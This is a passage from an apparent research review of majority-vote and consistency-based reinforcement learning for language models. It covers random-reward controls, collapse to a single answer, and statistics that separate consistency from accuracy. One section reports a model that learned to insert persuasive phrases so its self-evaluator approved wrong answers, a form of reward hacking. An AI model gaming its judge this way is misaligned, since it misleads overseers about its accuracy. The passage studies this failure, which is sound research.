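Accuracy can rise during consistency training for reasons unrelated to the votes. For example, the model might learn to format its answers properly, or benefit from practice on mathematics whatever the reward. Separating these explanations requires additional runs with the same starting model, questions and settings but different rewards.

| Comparison run | Source of the reward | What a result similar to the majority-vote run would suggest |
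|---|---|---|
| Gold-reward control | Gold labels | Errors in the pseudo-labels cost little accuracy |
| Frozen pseudo-labels | Majority votes of the starting model | Updating the pseudo-labels during training adds little |
| Random reward | A coin flip for each rollout | The gain doesn't depend on which answers earn a reward |

The gold-reward control shows how much the model could have learned from these questions with these settings if every label had been right. If accuracy falls in the majority-vote run but not in the control, the settings alone can't have caused the decline.

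How well majority-vote rewards compare with rewards based on gold labels can depend on whether the trainer measures the accuracy of single samples or of a vote. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, 20 updates with majority-vote rewards raised single-sample accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, by 23.7 points, about 90% of the 26.2-point gain from gold rewards. But they raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote by only 2.6 points, about a quarter of the 9.9-point gain from gold rewards. Each run also needs repeating with different random seeds, because after ten updates in this experiment, the advantage of gold rewards was smaller than the difference between two runs with the same reward.

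Freezing the pseudo-labels removes the feedback loop in which the model being trained also generates its next labels. Shafayat and colleagues stored majority-vote labels from their starting model and trained on them throughout. Training was much more stable than with the usual method, and accuracy was comparable. Some of the stored labels were wrong, so wrong labels from the starting model weren't enough to cause collapse, and the continual relabelling was at least part of the cause.

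*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* is less favourable to frozen labels. They were nearly as accurate as fresh votes, but their updates contained much less of the change that gold labels would have made. The two results are compatible, because this one concerns the quality of individual updates, while Shafayat and colleagues measured accuracy over a long run. Less effective updates can still lead to a similar result if training doesn't break down.

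### Models that improve under random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* why the random-reward run is needed, even though a coin flip carries no information about which answers are right. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with five different rewards and measured how its accuracy on MATH-500 changed from a baseline of 49.4%.

| Reward | Which rollouts earn it | Gain in points |
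|---|---|---|
| Gold | Those that match the gold label | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that match a wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Each rollout, with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards gave 21.4 of the 27.1 points gained with majority votes. If the effects simply add up, the votes themselves contributed about 5.7 points and gold labels about 7.7. Without the random-reward run, majority votes would have seemed almost as good as gold labels. Shafayat and colleagues used this model for their main experiments, and Zuo and colleagues' AIME 2024 result also came from a Qwen model, so part of the gains in those papers may not depend on voting.

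Shao and colleagues found that random and incorrect rewards usually didn't help Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gains were much smaller on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data was collected. Rewards other than gold changed its accuracy on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Researchers disagree about why random rewards work. If rewards are independent of the answers, their effect on the model should average out to zero. Shao and colleagues argue that it doesn't because of clipping, which limits how far an update in their training algorithm, GRPO, can move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. A probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6. For a probability of 0.9, the limits are 0.72 and 1.08, but no probability can exceed 1, so only the lower limit has any effect.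 Clipping therefore restricts only decreases for tokens that were already likely, and random rewards tend to make those tokens more likely still.

Shao and colleagues argue that this strengthens a useful habit of Qwen2.5-Math models, which often write Python code as part of their reasoning even though they can't run it. Answers containing code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random or incorrect rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

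*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also gives clipping a role, but argues that it brings out memorized answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems after seeing the first 60% of each, while Llama3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. This suggests that Qwen had seen many of the problems before. Random rewards did not meaningfully improve performance on newly generated ten-step calculations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that such rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

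According to *Checking the Checkers*, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds the clipping effect too small to explain the gains and attributes them to the strength of the starting model. A strong model produces fewer wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer of them by accident.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that none of these explanations was complete. They observed gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic problems, which memorized benchmark answers can't easily explain. They then trained two checkpoints of one OLMo model, from just before and just after the start of a later stage of its original training, on identical rollouts with identical random rewards. With rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With rollouts from the later checkpoint, they gained 2.9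 and 13.7 respectively. The accuracy of the rollouts can't explain the difference between the two models in either case, because both were trained on the same rollouts.

The prompt also affected accuracy. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and in the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. They conclude that random rewards can bring out an ability the model already has but doesn't reliably use.

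In their experiment with identical rollouts, the later checkpoint went from 13.5% to 80% in the best of 16 runs, but the average gain was 4.5 points. Only someone with gold labels could have picked out the best run. The best-of-16 result is relevant to their question of what training can achieve, but a control should report the average across seeds.

*Checking the Checkers* treats the dispute as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. A trainer can allow for all these explanations by including a random-reward run, testing at least one model from another family, and using test questions written after the model's training data was collected.

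The starting accuracy also needs checking, because a model whose first score is lowered by an unsuitable prompt will appear to learn more than it did. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was very sensitive to its prompt, and that even irrelevant text could sometimes give it a high starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reported discrepancies between the scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and official or standardized evaluations of the same models. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given a few worked examples in its prompt.

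### Putting some gold labels into the reward

A trainer with a few gold labels could also use them in the reward instead of holding them all out. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested this with a reward based on self-evaluation instead of majority voting. After their model solved a grade-school mathematics problem, they asked it whether its answer was correct. The reward was the log probability it gave to "Yes".

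Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write things like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", which made it more likely to approve wrong solutions. Averaging the judgments of four different models didn't prevent this.

Rentschler and Roberts then gave the evaluator the gold label on a fraction of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable with labels on 10% of problems and declined only slightly with labels on 1%. So few labels may have helped because the model had no information, while writing a solution, about whether the evaluator would be given the right answer. Persuasive wrong answers would then sometimes earn a very low reward. The experiment doesn't show whether the same fractions would stabilize majority-vote training, where the errors come from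 the vote and not from a judge that the model can persuade.

Held-out labels would have let the trainer stop this run before accuracy fell, but the reward would still have favoured persuasive wrong answers. Putting labels in the reward weakens that incentive, but the trainer can then no longer use those questions to measure accuracy, because the model has learned from their answers. A run with labels in the reward still needs separate stopping, test and audit sets. It also needs another comparison run, trained on the labelled fraction alone, to show how much of the improvement could have come from those few gold labels.

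## What happens to accuracy as majority-vote training continues?

In many runs, accuracy at first rises about as fast as it would with gold labels. Later, it levels off and stays there in some of these runs but collapses in others.

### Accuracy over a long run

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of math problems. For each set, they also did a control run with gold rewards. They measured single-sample accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, an easier American competition.

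| Training problems | Early accuracy, compared with gold rewards | Later accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 1983–2023 (919 problems) | Similar | Similar or better over ten passes |
| MATH (12,000 problems) | Similar | Collapse when training continues beyond two passes |
| DAPO (17,398 problems) | Similar | Peak at 400 to 600 updates, then collapse |

These runs differed in length, so the table doesn't show that the AIME problems are safer to train on. At 16 questions per update, ten passes through the 919 AIME problems take about 570 updates, and the DAPO run was only around its peak by then. But the MATH run lasted longer, with two passes taking 1,500 updates.

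On DAPO, accuracy peaked when the model had seen roughly half the problems, once each. Peak accuracy was about 75% of what the gold-reward run eventually reached. Accuracy then fell sharply just as the majority-vote reward jumped, while the gold-reward run kept improving slowly. Repeated practice on the same questions can't explain the collapse, because the model hadn't yet seen any problem twice. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO and stayed stable on MATH.

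He and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on DAPO with 64 questions per update. Early on, majority-vote rewards matched or beat gold rewards on all three competition benchmarks. The researchers then looked for settings that would postpone the fall:

- **Rollouts.** With 32 rollouts per question the model collapsed within 180 updates, and with 16 within 220. With eight or fewer it stayed stable for a full pass, or about 270 updates.
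- **Mini-batch size.** A program can split one batch of rollouts into many small parameter changes. The later changes then rely on votes cast by an older version of the model. With the smallest mini-batches, the model collapsed within 20 updates.
- **Penalty for drift.** Penalizing distance from the original model delayed collapse by only about 40 updates.

Extra rollouts make the vote less noisy but can't correct a wrong preference, and He and colleagues suggest that the stronger signal speeds up convergence. When they combined the most stable settings and kept training, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the data.

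### When every answer becomes "1"

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, give the clearest numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 MATH problems, with 128 questions per update and eight rollouts for each, and checked the rollouts against gold labels throughout. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. (A majority-vote reward can't exceed 1, so these totals probably include the extra point that the paper's own method gives for a readable final answer.)

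Over the last 50 updates, the share of rollouts answering "1" approached 100%. By the end, the model was right only on the roughly 2.4% of questions whose gold label is 1.

The model converged on the same answer to every question, including questions where that answer had been uncommon. If training had only sharpened the answers to each question separately, each question would have converged on its own most common answer, and accuracy would have ended near the starting model's majority-vote accuracy.

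Ye and colleagues attribute this to the parameters that all questions share. Some of these affect how likely the model is to write "1" as its final answer to any question. When "1" wins the vote on one question, the update can make it slightly more likely on all the others. Suppose "1" starts with a probability of 10% on another question, and updates elsewhere keep doubling its odds. Its probability rises to 18%, then 31%, 47% and 64%. By then it wins the vote on this question too, which makes it more likely on all the rest. Gold labels would interrupt this process because "1" would get no reward on questions where it is wrong.

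In a simplified mathematical model, the end state is stable. Once nearly every rollout gives the answer "1", any other answer loses the vote and becomes rarer still.

The drift penalty offers little protection because it adds up over all the tokens in a rollout, and the final answer contains only a few of them. Changing the answer therefore adds much less to the penalty than changing the reasoning. Ye and colleagues found that drift rose sharply on answer tokens and much more slowly on reasoning tokens. In one of their examples, the model had to add the positions of a graph's two vertical asymptotes. It correctly found −2/3 and −1 and added them to get −5/3, but then gave 1 as its final answer.

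The collapsed model in Shafayat and colleagues' study also answered "1", but its reasoning had turned into unrelated text. Their drift penalty was a fifth as strong, which may partly explain this, although the models and training data also differed.

### What the reward alone would have suggested

A researcher who watched only the reward in the DAPO run of Shafayat and colleagues would have had no reason to stop.

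| Stage | Reward | Gold accuracy | Likely conclusion from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First few hundred updates | Rises | Rises about as fast as with gold rewards | Training is working |
| Around 400 to 600 updates | Still gives no sign of a problem | Peaks | Training should continue |
| Collapse | Jumps | Falls sharply | The model has made a breakthrough |
| After collapse | Near its maximum | Very low | Training has succeeded |

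Stopping training at a fixed reward level wouldn't solve the problem, because healthy runs can also reach very high rewards. When Shafayat et al. trained only on easier DAPO problems, the reward quickly settled at about 0.9 and accuracy held up. In experiments by He et al., training on just 32 problems brought the reward close to 1 without any collapse.

### Other rewards, other failures

He et al. also compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's confidence in its own text. They used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and DAPO again and tuned the settings for each reward separately. They found three patterns of failure.

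Majority voting and self-certainty declined most gradually, and neither collapsed within one pass through the data. Self-certainty rewards the model for strong preferences among possible next tokens, measured by how far their probabilities are from equal.

In a second pattern, the model's answers became too short when the reward was the probability of the whole rollout. That probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so the reward favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a rollout of ten tokens has a probability of about 0.35, and one of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.00003.

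The remaining two rewards average the model's confidence over all the tokens in a rollout. Length no longer lowers the reward, but repetition raises it, because text that has already appeared several times is easy to predict. Models trained with these rewards padded their answers with repeated text.

The 25 single-problem runs described earlier used one of these averaged rewards, based on the log probability of each token, so they aren't direct evidence about majority voting. Each run's outcome depended on whether the rollout with the highest reward was usually right. That rollout was right most of the time on the two problems where the answer changed from wrong to right, but alternated between right and wrong on the one where the answer changed from right to wrong.

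The model also improved on two unseen problems after training, one at a time, on other problems whose rewarded rollouts were mostly wrong. But those two were the same problems that had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so it was probably already close to solving them. The experiment shows that reinforcing wrong answers to one problem can help with another, but two test problems are too few to show how often this happens or how often the model gets worse.

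### Why small training sets are safer

He and colleagues varied the number of DAPO problems while keeping the amount of training the same, at 600 updates with 32 questions each.

| Training problems | Average times the model sees each one | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable with all three random seeds |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | About 38 | Reward rises and accuracy falls with all three seeds |
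| 2,048 to 16,384 | About 9 to 1 | Reward rises and accuracy falls |

Shafayat and colleagues suggest why the size of the training set matters. With a few dozen questions, the model soon settles on an answer to each one, and unanimous votes don't change it further. With thousands of questions, it keeps encountering ones on which its answers disagree, and giving the same answer to everything is an easy way to remove the disagreement. They add that the model drifts less when the training set is small. After 600 updates, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32.

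This makes test-time training, in which a model trains on the unlabelled test questions before answering them, relatively safe. When He and colleagues did this with the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and then levelled off, and it also improved on AIME 2024. Shafayat and colleagues found no collapse on AIME 2024 either. Their gains were modest, however, because they compared the trained model's majority vote with the original model's majority vote, which is harder to beat than a single answer.

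Test-time training can still have a cost. Ye and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct this way for 30 passes on mathematics benchmarks and report that majority voting lowered its average score from 36.92 to 35.09. They describe this as a fall in single-sample accuracy. But the average also includes pass@k, the fraction of questions that the model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. Separating the two gives a different picture:

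| Average over five benchmarks | Before training | After majority-vote training |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sample accuracy | 27.6% | 33.2% |
| Pass@k | 46.3% | 37.0% |

The model became more accurate on average, but the number of problems it solved at least once fell. The drop was clearest on AIME 2024. Before training, the model solved seven of the 30 problems at least once in 16 attempts, and its single-sample accuracy was 6.9%. Afterwards, it solved two problems on every attempt and the other 28 on none, for an accuracy of 6.7%.

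### Which models and subjects fail?

The most successful runs used Qwen models on mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* tests whether the results carry over to other models and to science questions. The researchers trained each model on 1,024 questions that it had answered correctly at least once, but not every time, in 16 attempts. With majority-vote rewards, only the mathematics-specialized Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made lasting gains, in both mathematics and science. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while, then collapsed after 500 updates. The Llama model didn't improve.

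In a separate experiment, the researchers used gold labels but replaced some of them with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels replaced, while Llama got worse once half were wrong. Wrong labels may therefore harm Qwen models less when the labels stay fixed than when the model keeps generating new ones. The comparison isn't exact, though, because at least 30% of the labels were still correct, and majority voting can produce a smaller share of correct labels.

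Fine-tuning Llama before reinforcement learning can prevent this failure. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on solutions to 43,500 mathematics problems. Majority-vote training then improved accuracy if the solutions included the full reasoning, but not if they gave only the final solution to the same problems. Training first on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text made the gains larger, but only in combination with the full reasoning.

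The researchers attribute this to more faithful reasoning, meaning that the steps support the answer. Fine-tuning could also have helped by making the first votes more accurate, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

He and colleagues likewise found that a model's earlier training affects whether and when it collapses. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by update 200, but a model from the same family with additional training on worked reasoning stayed stable. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by update 40, and its fine-tuned version collapsed later. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse tended to gain more from training with gold rewards.

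Studies disagree on whether larger models collapse sooner. He and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama variant sooner than its 3-billion-parameter counterpart. They suggest that larger models are more sensitive to errors in the votes. Ye and colleagues found that weaker models were more likely to collapse, and that Qwen3-14B-Base declined only slowly. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 76.3% to 79.8%, then fell to 75.1% by the end of ten passes. The difference may come from the training questions. He and colleagues used the harder DAPO problems, where a larger model's majority answer would still often be wrong.

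### Do the proposed remedies prevent collapse?

Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO for three passes, or about 1,090 updates, roughly twice as many as the run on the full set took to reach its peak. Accuracy didn't collapse, and it reached about the same level as gold-reward training on all of DAPO. Results were similar whether they chose the questions by accuracy, which requires gold labels, or by majority share, which doesn't. They expect that collapse could still occur with more training, so using easier questions is best understood as a way to delay it.

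Shafayat and colleagues kept training stable by storing the starting model's majority votes and using them as fixed labels. This addresses the cause of the collapse to "1". If the stored labels differ from question to question, a model that always answers "1" earns a reward only where the stored label is 1. However, the wrong labels remain, and the model can still learn them.

Answer masking, the method Ye and colleagues propose, leaves the final answer's tokens out of the update, so training changes only the reasoning and formatting. It also gives each rollout a reward proportional to its answer's share of the vote, and adds votes by showing the model pairs of its own solutions. Reworded voting, an existing method, takes votes on both the original question and a paraphrase, and uses each result to reward answers to the other version. The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks covering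 mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | Reworded voting | Answer masking | Gold rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0% | 32.6% | 34.7% | 35.2% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0% | 30.9% | 30.5% | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 41.4% | 41.3% | 43.3% | 43.9% |

Masking comes close to gold rewards, but its advantage over majority voting is only 0.3 to 2.6 points. That is partly because Ye and colleagues used a validation set to pick the best checkpoint for methods that collapsed late. The advantage would be much larger for someone training without labels, who couldn't do this. In ten-pass runs with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, majority voting ended with accuracy near zero, while the masked run stayed stable. Qwen3-14B-Base ended training at 80.3% with masking and 75.1% with majority voting. Reworded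 voting didn't collapse to a single answer in the long runs, but its outputs became increasingly random.

Removing the mask but keeping the rest of the method brought the collapse back. With partial masking, training stayed stable when answer tokens received a quarter of the usual update, declined gradually at a half, and collapsed quickly at three quarters.

Ye and colleagues offer a proof that masking prevents all questions from converging on one answer. But the model could still learn to write reasoning that leads to a popular answer, and they rule this out only by arguing that the drift penalty would be too large. In the experiments, masking prevented collapse for ten passes, or about 580 updates, but whether it would do so indefinitely is unknown.

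**Abstaining on weak majorities.** In *What If Consensus Lies?*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) reward the leading answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the vote and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalize answers that are both rare and associated with uncertain reasoning. They tested this method in test-time training with 32 votes per question.

The largest effect was on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 10.1%. Majority voting raised this to 14.5% before accuracy declined, while the new method raised it to 41.6% without a similar decline. Minerva accounts for most of the method's average advantage with this model, which was 7.7 points across all five benchmarks but 2.8 points without Minerva. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, the method reached 29.5% on Minerva, below majority voting's 31.6%. Yan and colleagues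 think that the smaller model's votes were so scattered that it rarely received a positive reward.

The penalties for unlikely answers may matter more than abstaining. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-3B reached 8.4% with the full method, 3.9% without the voting thresholds and 1.2% without the penalties. These differences are only one or two problems out of 30, but the penalties also made more difference on AMC, where removing the thresholds had almost no effect.

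The thresholds can prevent a weak majority for a wrong answer from growing, which may stop a collapse from starting. They don't help once a wrong answer is popular. For example, if a model answers "1" to every question, that answer gets 100% of the vote and meets both thresholds.

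## How much of a gain in consistency does better accuracy explain?

Collapse is easy to detect with gold labels because accuracy falls sharply. It is harder to interpret a run in which consistency rises by 20 points while accuracy barely changes.

Comparing pairs of answers to the same question shows how much of such a rise comes from correct answers and how much from wrong agreement. Suppose each question has one correct answer, and two answers agree only if they are identical. Two correct answers then always agree, and a correct answer never agrees with a wrong one. Two wrong answers may or may not agree. This means that

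agreement = share of pairs with both answers correct + share of pairs in wrong agreement

Both answers here come from the same model, although two different models can also agree on a wrong answer. The table shows 100 pairs before and after training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 40 | 45 |
| One correct | 30 | 20 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 10 | 25 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 20 | 10 |
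| Consistency | 50% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 55% |

Training raised consistency by 20 points, but the number of correct answers stayed at 110 out of 200. Fifteen of the 20 points come from wrong agreement. The other five come from correct answers matching each other more often, because fewer pairs now contain one right and one wrong answer.

Many studies report only accuracy A and consistency C, but these two figures are enough to put limits on wrong agreement. It must be at least C − A and at most (1 + C)/2 − A. The lower limit holds because the share of pairs with both answers correct can't exceed accuracy. The upper limit holds because pairs with exactly one correct answer are disagreements, so their share can't exceed 1 − C. For the trained model above, the limits are 15% and 30%, and the actual figure is 25%.

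Models with the same accuracy can differ widely in consistency. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) gives the example of a model that scores 60% in each of two languages but fails on completely different questions. Both answers would be right on only 20% of the questions, and consistency would also be 20%. If the model instead failed on the same questions and made the same mistakes, its consistency would be 100%.

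### How often do wrong answers agree?

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how consistently GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 800 finance questions, mostly from professional exams. They reworded and translated the questions, reordered the options and made several other kinds of change. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

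Answers with consistency scores below 0.8 were still wrong more often, 34% of the time compared with 6% for the rest. But about 90% of answers scored 0.8 or higher, so most of the mistakes were in that group.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) says consistency training can improve accuracy because correct answers recur more often than wrong ones. Prasad and colleagues explained the benefit of voting similarly. This pattern fits the difference between 6% and 34%, but it is only a tendency. In the paper's experiment on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, training for consistency alone produced large gains in consistency, but accuracy was 59%, compared with 61% for the untrained system.

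Different training methods can also have opposite effects on the same model's accuracy. In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama3.1-8B to answer general-knowledge questions consistently across languages. An existing method, CALM, raised their consistency score by 3.0 points but lowered accuracy by 2.2 points in English and 5.0 points in other languages. Their own method, DCO, raised consistency by 9.4 points and accuracy by about 7.5 points. Better accuracy can't explain the consistency gain with CALM, but it could explain much of the gain with DCO, though the averages don't show how much.

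### The consistency expected from accuracy alone

Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, propose a test for cases where both figures rise. They sort pairs of answers into three groups: both correct, one correct and both wrong. They then calculate how consistent the new method would be if pairs in each group agreed as often as they did under the old one:

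expected consistency = Σ (old agreement rate in group s) · (new share of pairs in group s)

In the worked example, the old agreement rates are 100% for pairs with both answers correct, 0% for those with one correct and 10/30 for those with both wrong. The new shares of pairs in these groups are 45%, 20% and 35%, so expected consistency is 45 + 0 + 35 × 10/30, or 56.7%. Actual consistency is 70%, so by this test, better accuracy does not explain 13.3 points of the 20-point gain in consistency.

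Diskind and colleagues describe such a gain as intrinsic consistency. But under exact matching, two correct answers always agree and a correct answer never agrees with a wrong one, so the gain can only come from more agreement between wrong answers. Here, 25 of the pairs with both answers wrong agree, compared with the 11.7 expected at the old rate.

Two standard procedures can check whether a difference like this could be due to chance. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test compares the two methods within each group and then combines the results. In the example, only the group with both answers wrong contributes. In that group, 35 of the 65 pairs agree across both columns. The second column also contains 35 pairs. If the method made no difference, about 18.8 of those should agree, but 25 do. If the pairs are independent, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

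The other procedure is logistic regression, which estimates how much the new method multiplies the odds of agreement when the group stays the same. Among pairs with both answers wrong, the odds rise from 0.5 (10 to 20) before training to 2.5 (25 to 10) afterwards, a factor of five. The regression coefficient is the natural logarithm of this factor, 1.61.

Diskind and colleagues applied the test to factual questions in 13 languages. They compared asking a question directly with three ways of prompting the model to reason first: in the question's language, in a language it chose, or in each of a fixed set of languages, followed by a vote.

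| Old method | New method | Old consistency | Expected | Actual | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Same language | 49.8% | 56.8% | 58.5% | 0.23 |
| Direct question | Chosen language | 49.8% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 0.66 |
| Direct question | Vote across languages | 49.8% | 68.1% | 74.1% | 0.89 |
| Same language | Chosen language | 58.5% | 67.8% | 70.8% | 0.43 |
| Same language | Vote across languages | 58.5% | 69.6% | 74.1% | 0.65 |

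Voting across languages raised consistency by 24.3 points compared with direct questions. By the test's estimate, changes in accuracy explain 18.3 of these points, leaving 6.0 unexplained. Both statistical procedures gave p-values below 0.001 in all five comparisons.

These results come from comparing prompting methods without changing any model's parameters, so they don't show what consistency training does. The same calculation would work for two checkpoints from a training run.

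Some of the extra 6 points may also come from correct answers becoming more alike, rather than from more agreement on wrong answers. A language model judged whether two answers conveyed the same information, and it could have marked two correct answers as different because one was more detailed.

When a model's wrong answers do match, the usual reason seems to be that it is especially likely to give one particular wrong answer to that question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, studied batches of repeated samples in which the most common answer was wrong. They used other batches on the same question to estimate how likely the model was to give each answer, then simulated independent answers with those probabilities. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all the observed agreement. For GPT-4.1, it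 reproduced 81–93% on multiple-choice science questions and 59–78% on AIME problems. The GPT-4.1 samples were collected differently, which may explain why its results differ from those of the other models.

### Where the test can mislead

The test can't detect anything on questions with only two possible answers. Two wrong answers to a yes/no question always match, so expected and actual consistency are equal. If a model started answering "yes" every time, the test would count the entire rise in consistency as the result of better accuracy, even if accuracy had fallen.

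In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) trained a medical model to give matching answers to reworded yes/no questions about chest X-rays. When they trained it only for consistency, it soon answered "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell to chance.

They prevented this by adding a term that rewarded answers matching the gold labels. Rewording then changed the answer on 7 of the 158 questions, down from 23, while the number of correct answers went from 133 to 130. If the correct answers refer to the original wording, the model was wrong on both wordings of between 2 and 25 questions before training, and of between 21 and 28 after it. Publishing the exact counts would have shown whether the model gave consistent but wrong answers more often after training.

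The p-values should be read with caution because treating pairs from the same question as independent makes the result look more certain than it is. Thirteen answers make 78 pairs, and changing one answer affects 12 of them. Diskind and colleagues used about 2,000 facts. If all the pairs for one fact carried only as much information as a single pair, the standard error of each consistency figure would be about 1.1 points. The 6-point gain would probably still be statistically significant, but the 1.7-point gain from reasoning in the same language might not be. It would be better to estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions many times and recalculating the result each time.

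A less obvious difficulty is that the new method changes which pairs are in each group. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, a method might correct both answers in the 20 pairs that had different wrong answers before training and change nothing else. There would then be 60 pairs with both answers correct, 30 with one correct and 10 with both wrong.

Accuracy rises from 55% to 75% and consistency from 50% to 70%. The whole gain in consistency comes from correct answers. The test calculates expected consistency by applying the old rate of agreement among wrong pairs, one third, to the wrong pairs that remain, which gives 63.3%. But all ten of those pairs agree, so the test reports a gain of 6.7 points beyond accuracy, even though the same ten pairs agreed on the same wrong answers before.

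This could easily have happened in Diskind and colleagues' experiments, where voting across languages raised accuracy from about 55% to 72%. Under exact matching, the limits given earlier would put wrong agreement between 0% and 20% of pairs with direct questions and between 2% and 15% with voting, so wrong agreement may even have fallen.

The simplest safeguard is to report wrong agreement as a share of all pairs, which would be 10% before and after in this example. Researchers can also group questions by how often the starting model answered them correctly, since training can't change that grouping. They should then measure the starting model again on fresh samples. Otherwise, questions it happened to do badly on the first time will seem to improve even without training.

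### Counting answers that are both consistent and correct

In an early study, *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested models such as BERT, which fill in missing words, on several wordings of the same fact. For example, "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" should be completed with the same television network. Besides accuracy and pairwise consistency, they reported a combined measure called Consistent-Acc, the share of facts that the model completed correctly in every wording.

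They then trained BERT on three types of fact and tested it on 25 others. The training combined a consistency objective with the usual task of filling in missing words.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistent-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Both objectives | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Ordinary practice only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| Consistency objective only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |

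More than half of the improvement in Consistent-Acc also appeared without the consistency objective. Trained on that objective alone, the model became far more consistent but lost most of its accuracy. If accuracy was similar across wordings, the share of pairs that agreed on a wrong answer rose from at most 34% to at least 64%.

A model can't raise its Consistent-Acc by repeating its mistakes. But Consistent-Acc also doesn't measure whether the model's wrong answers match, since the fact counts as a failure either way. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a similar measure for 13 more recent models, and also measured the share of questions that a model answered correctly in at least one wording. Up to 23% of questions changed between right and wrong when reworded, but average accuracy typically changed by no more than 5 points because changes in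 opposite directions largely cancelled out.

Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) labelled answers by hand in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*. In Chain of Guidance, GPT-4 rewords a question, answers each version, shortens the answers, and then chooses among these and the original reference answer, so the training still uses gold labels. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the resulting questions and answers, and compared it with a version that had ordinary fine-tuning.

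They wanted to know whether their gains came from more correct answers or just from a more uniform style, so they reported accuracy and the share of pairs with both answers correct. The shares with one correct and with none can be calculated from these, because accuracy equals the share with both correct plus half the share with one correct.

| Hand-labelled answers | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Chain of Guidance |
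|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.9% | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| Both correct | 32.6% | 32.5% | 34.7% |
| One correct (derived) | 34.6% | 39.6% | 36.8% |
| Both wrong (derived) | 32.8% | 27.9% | 28.5% |

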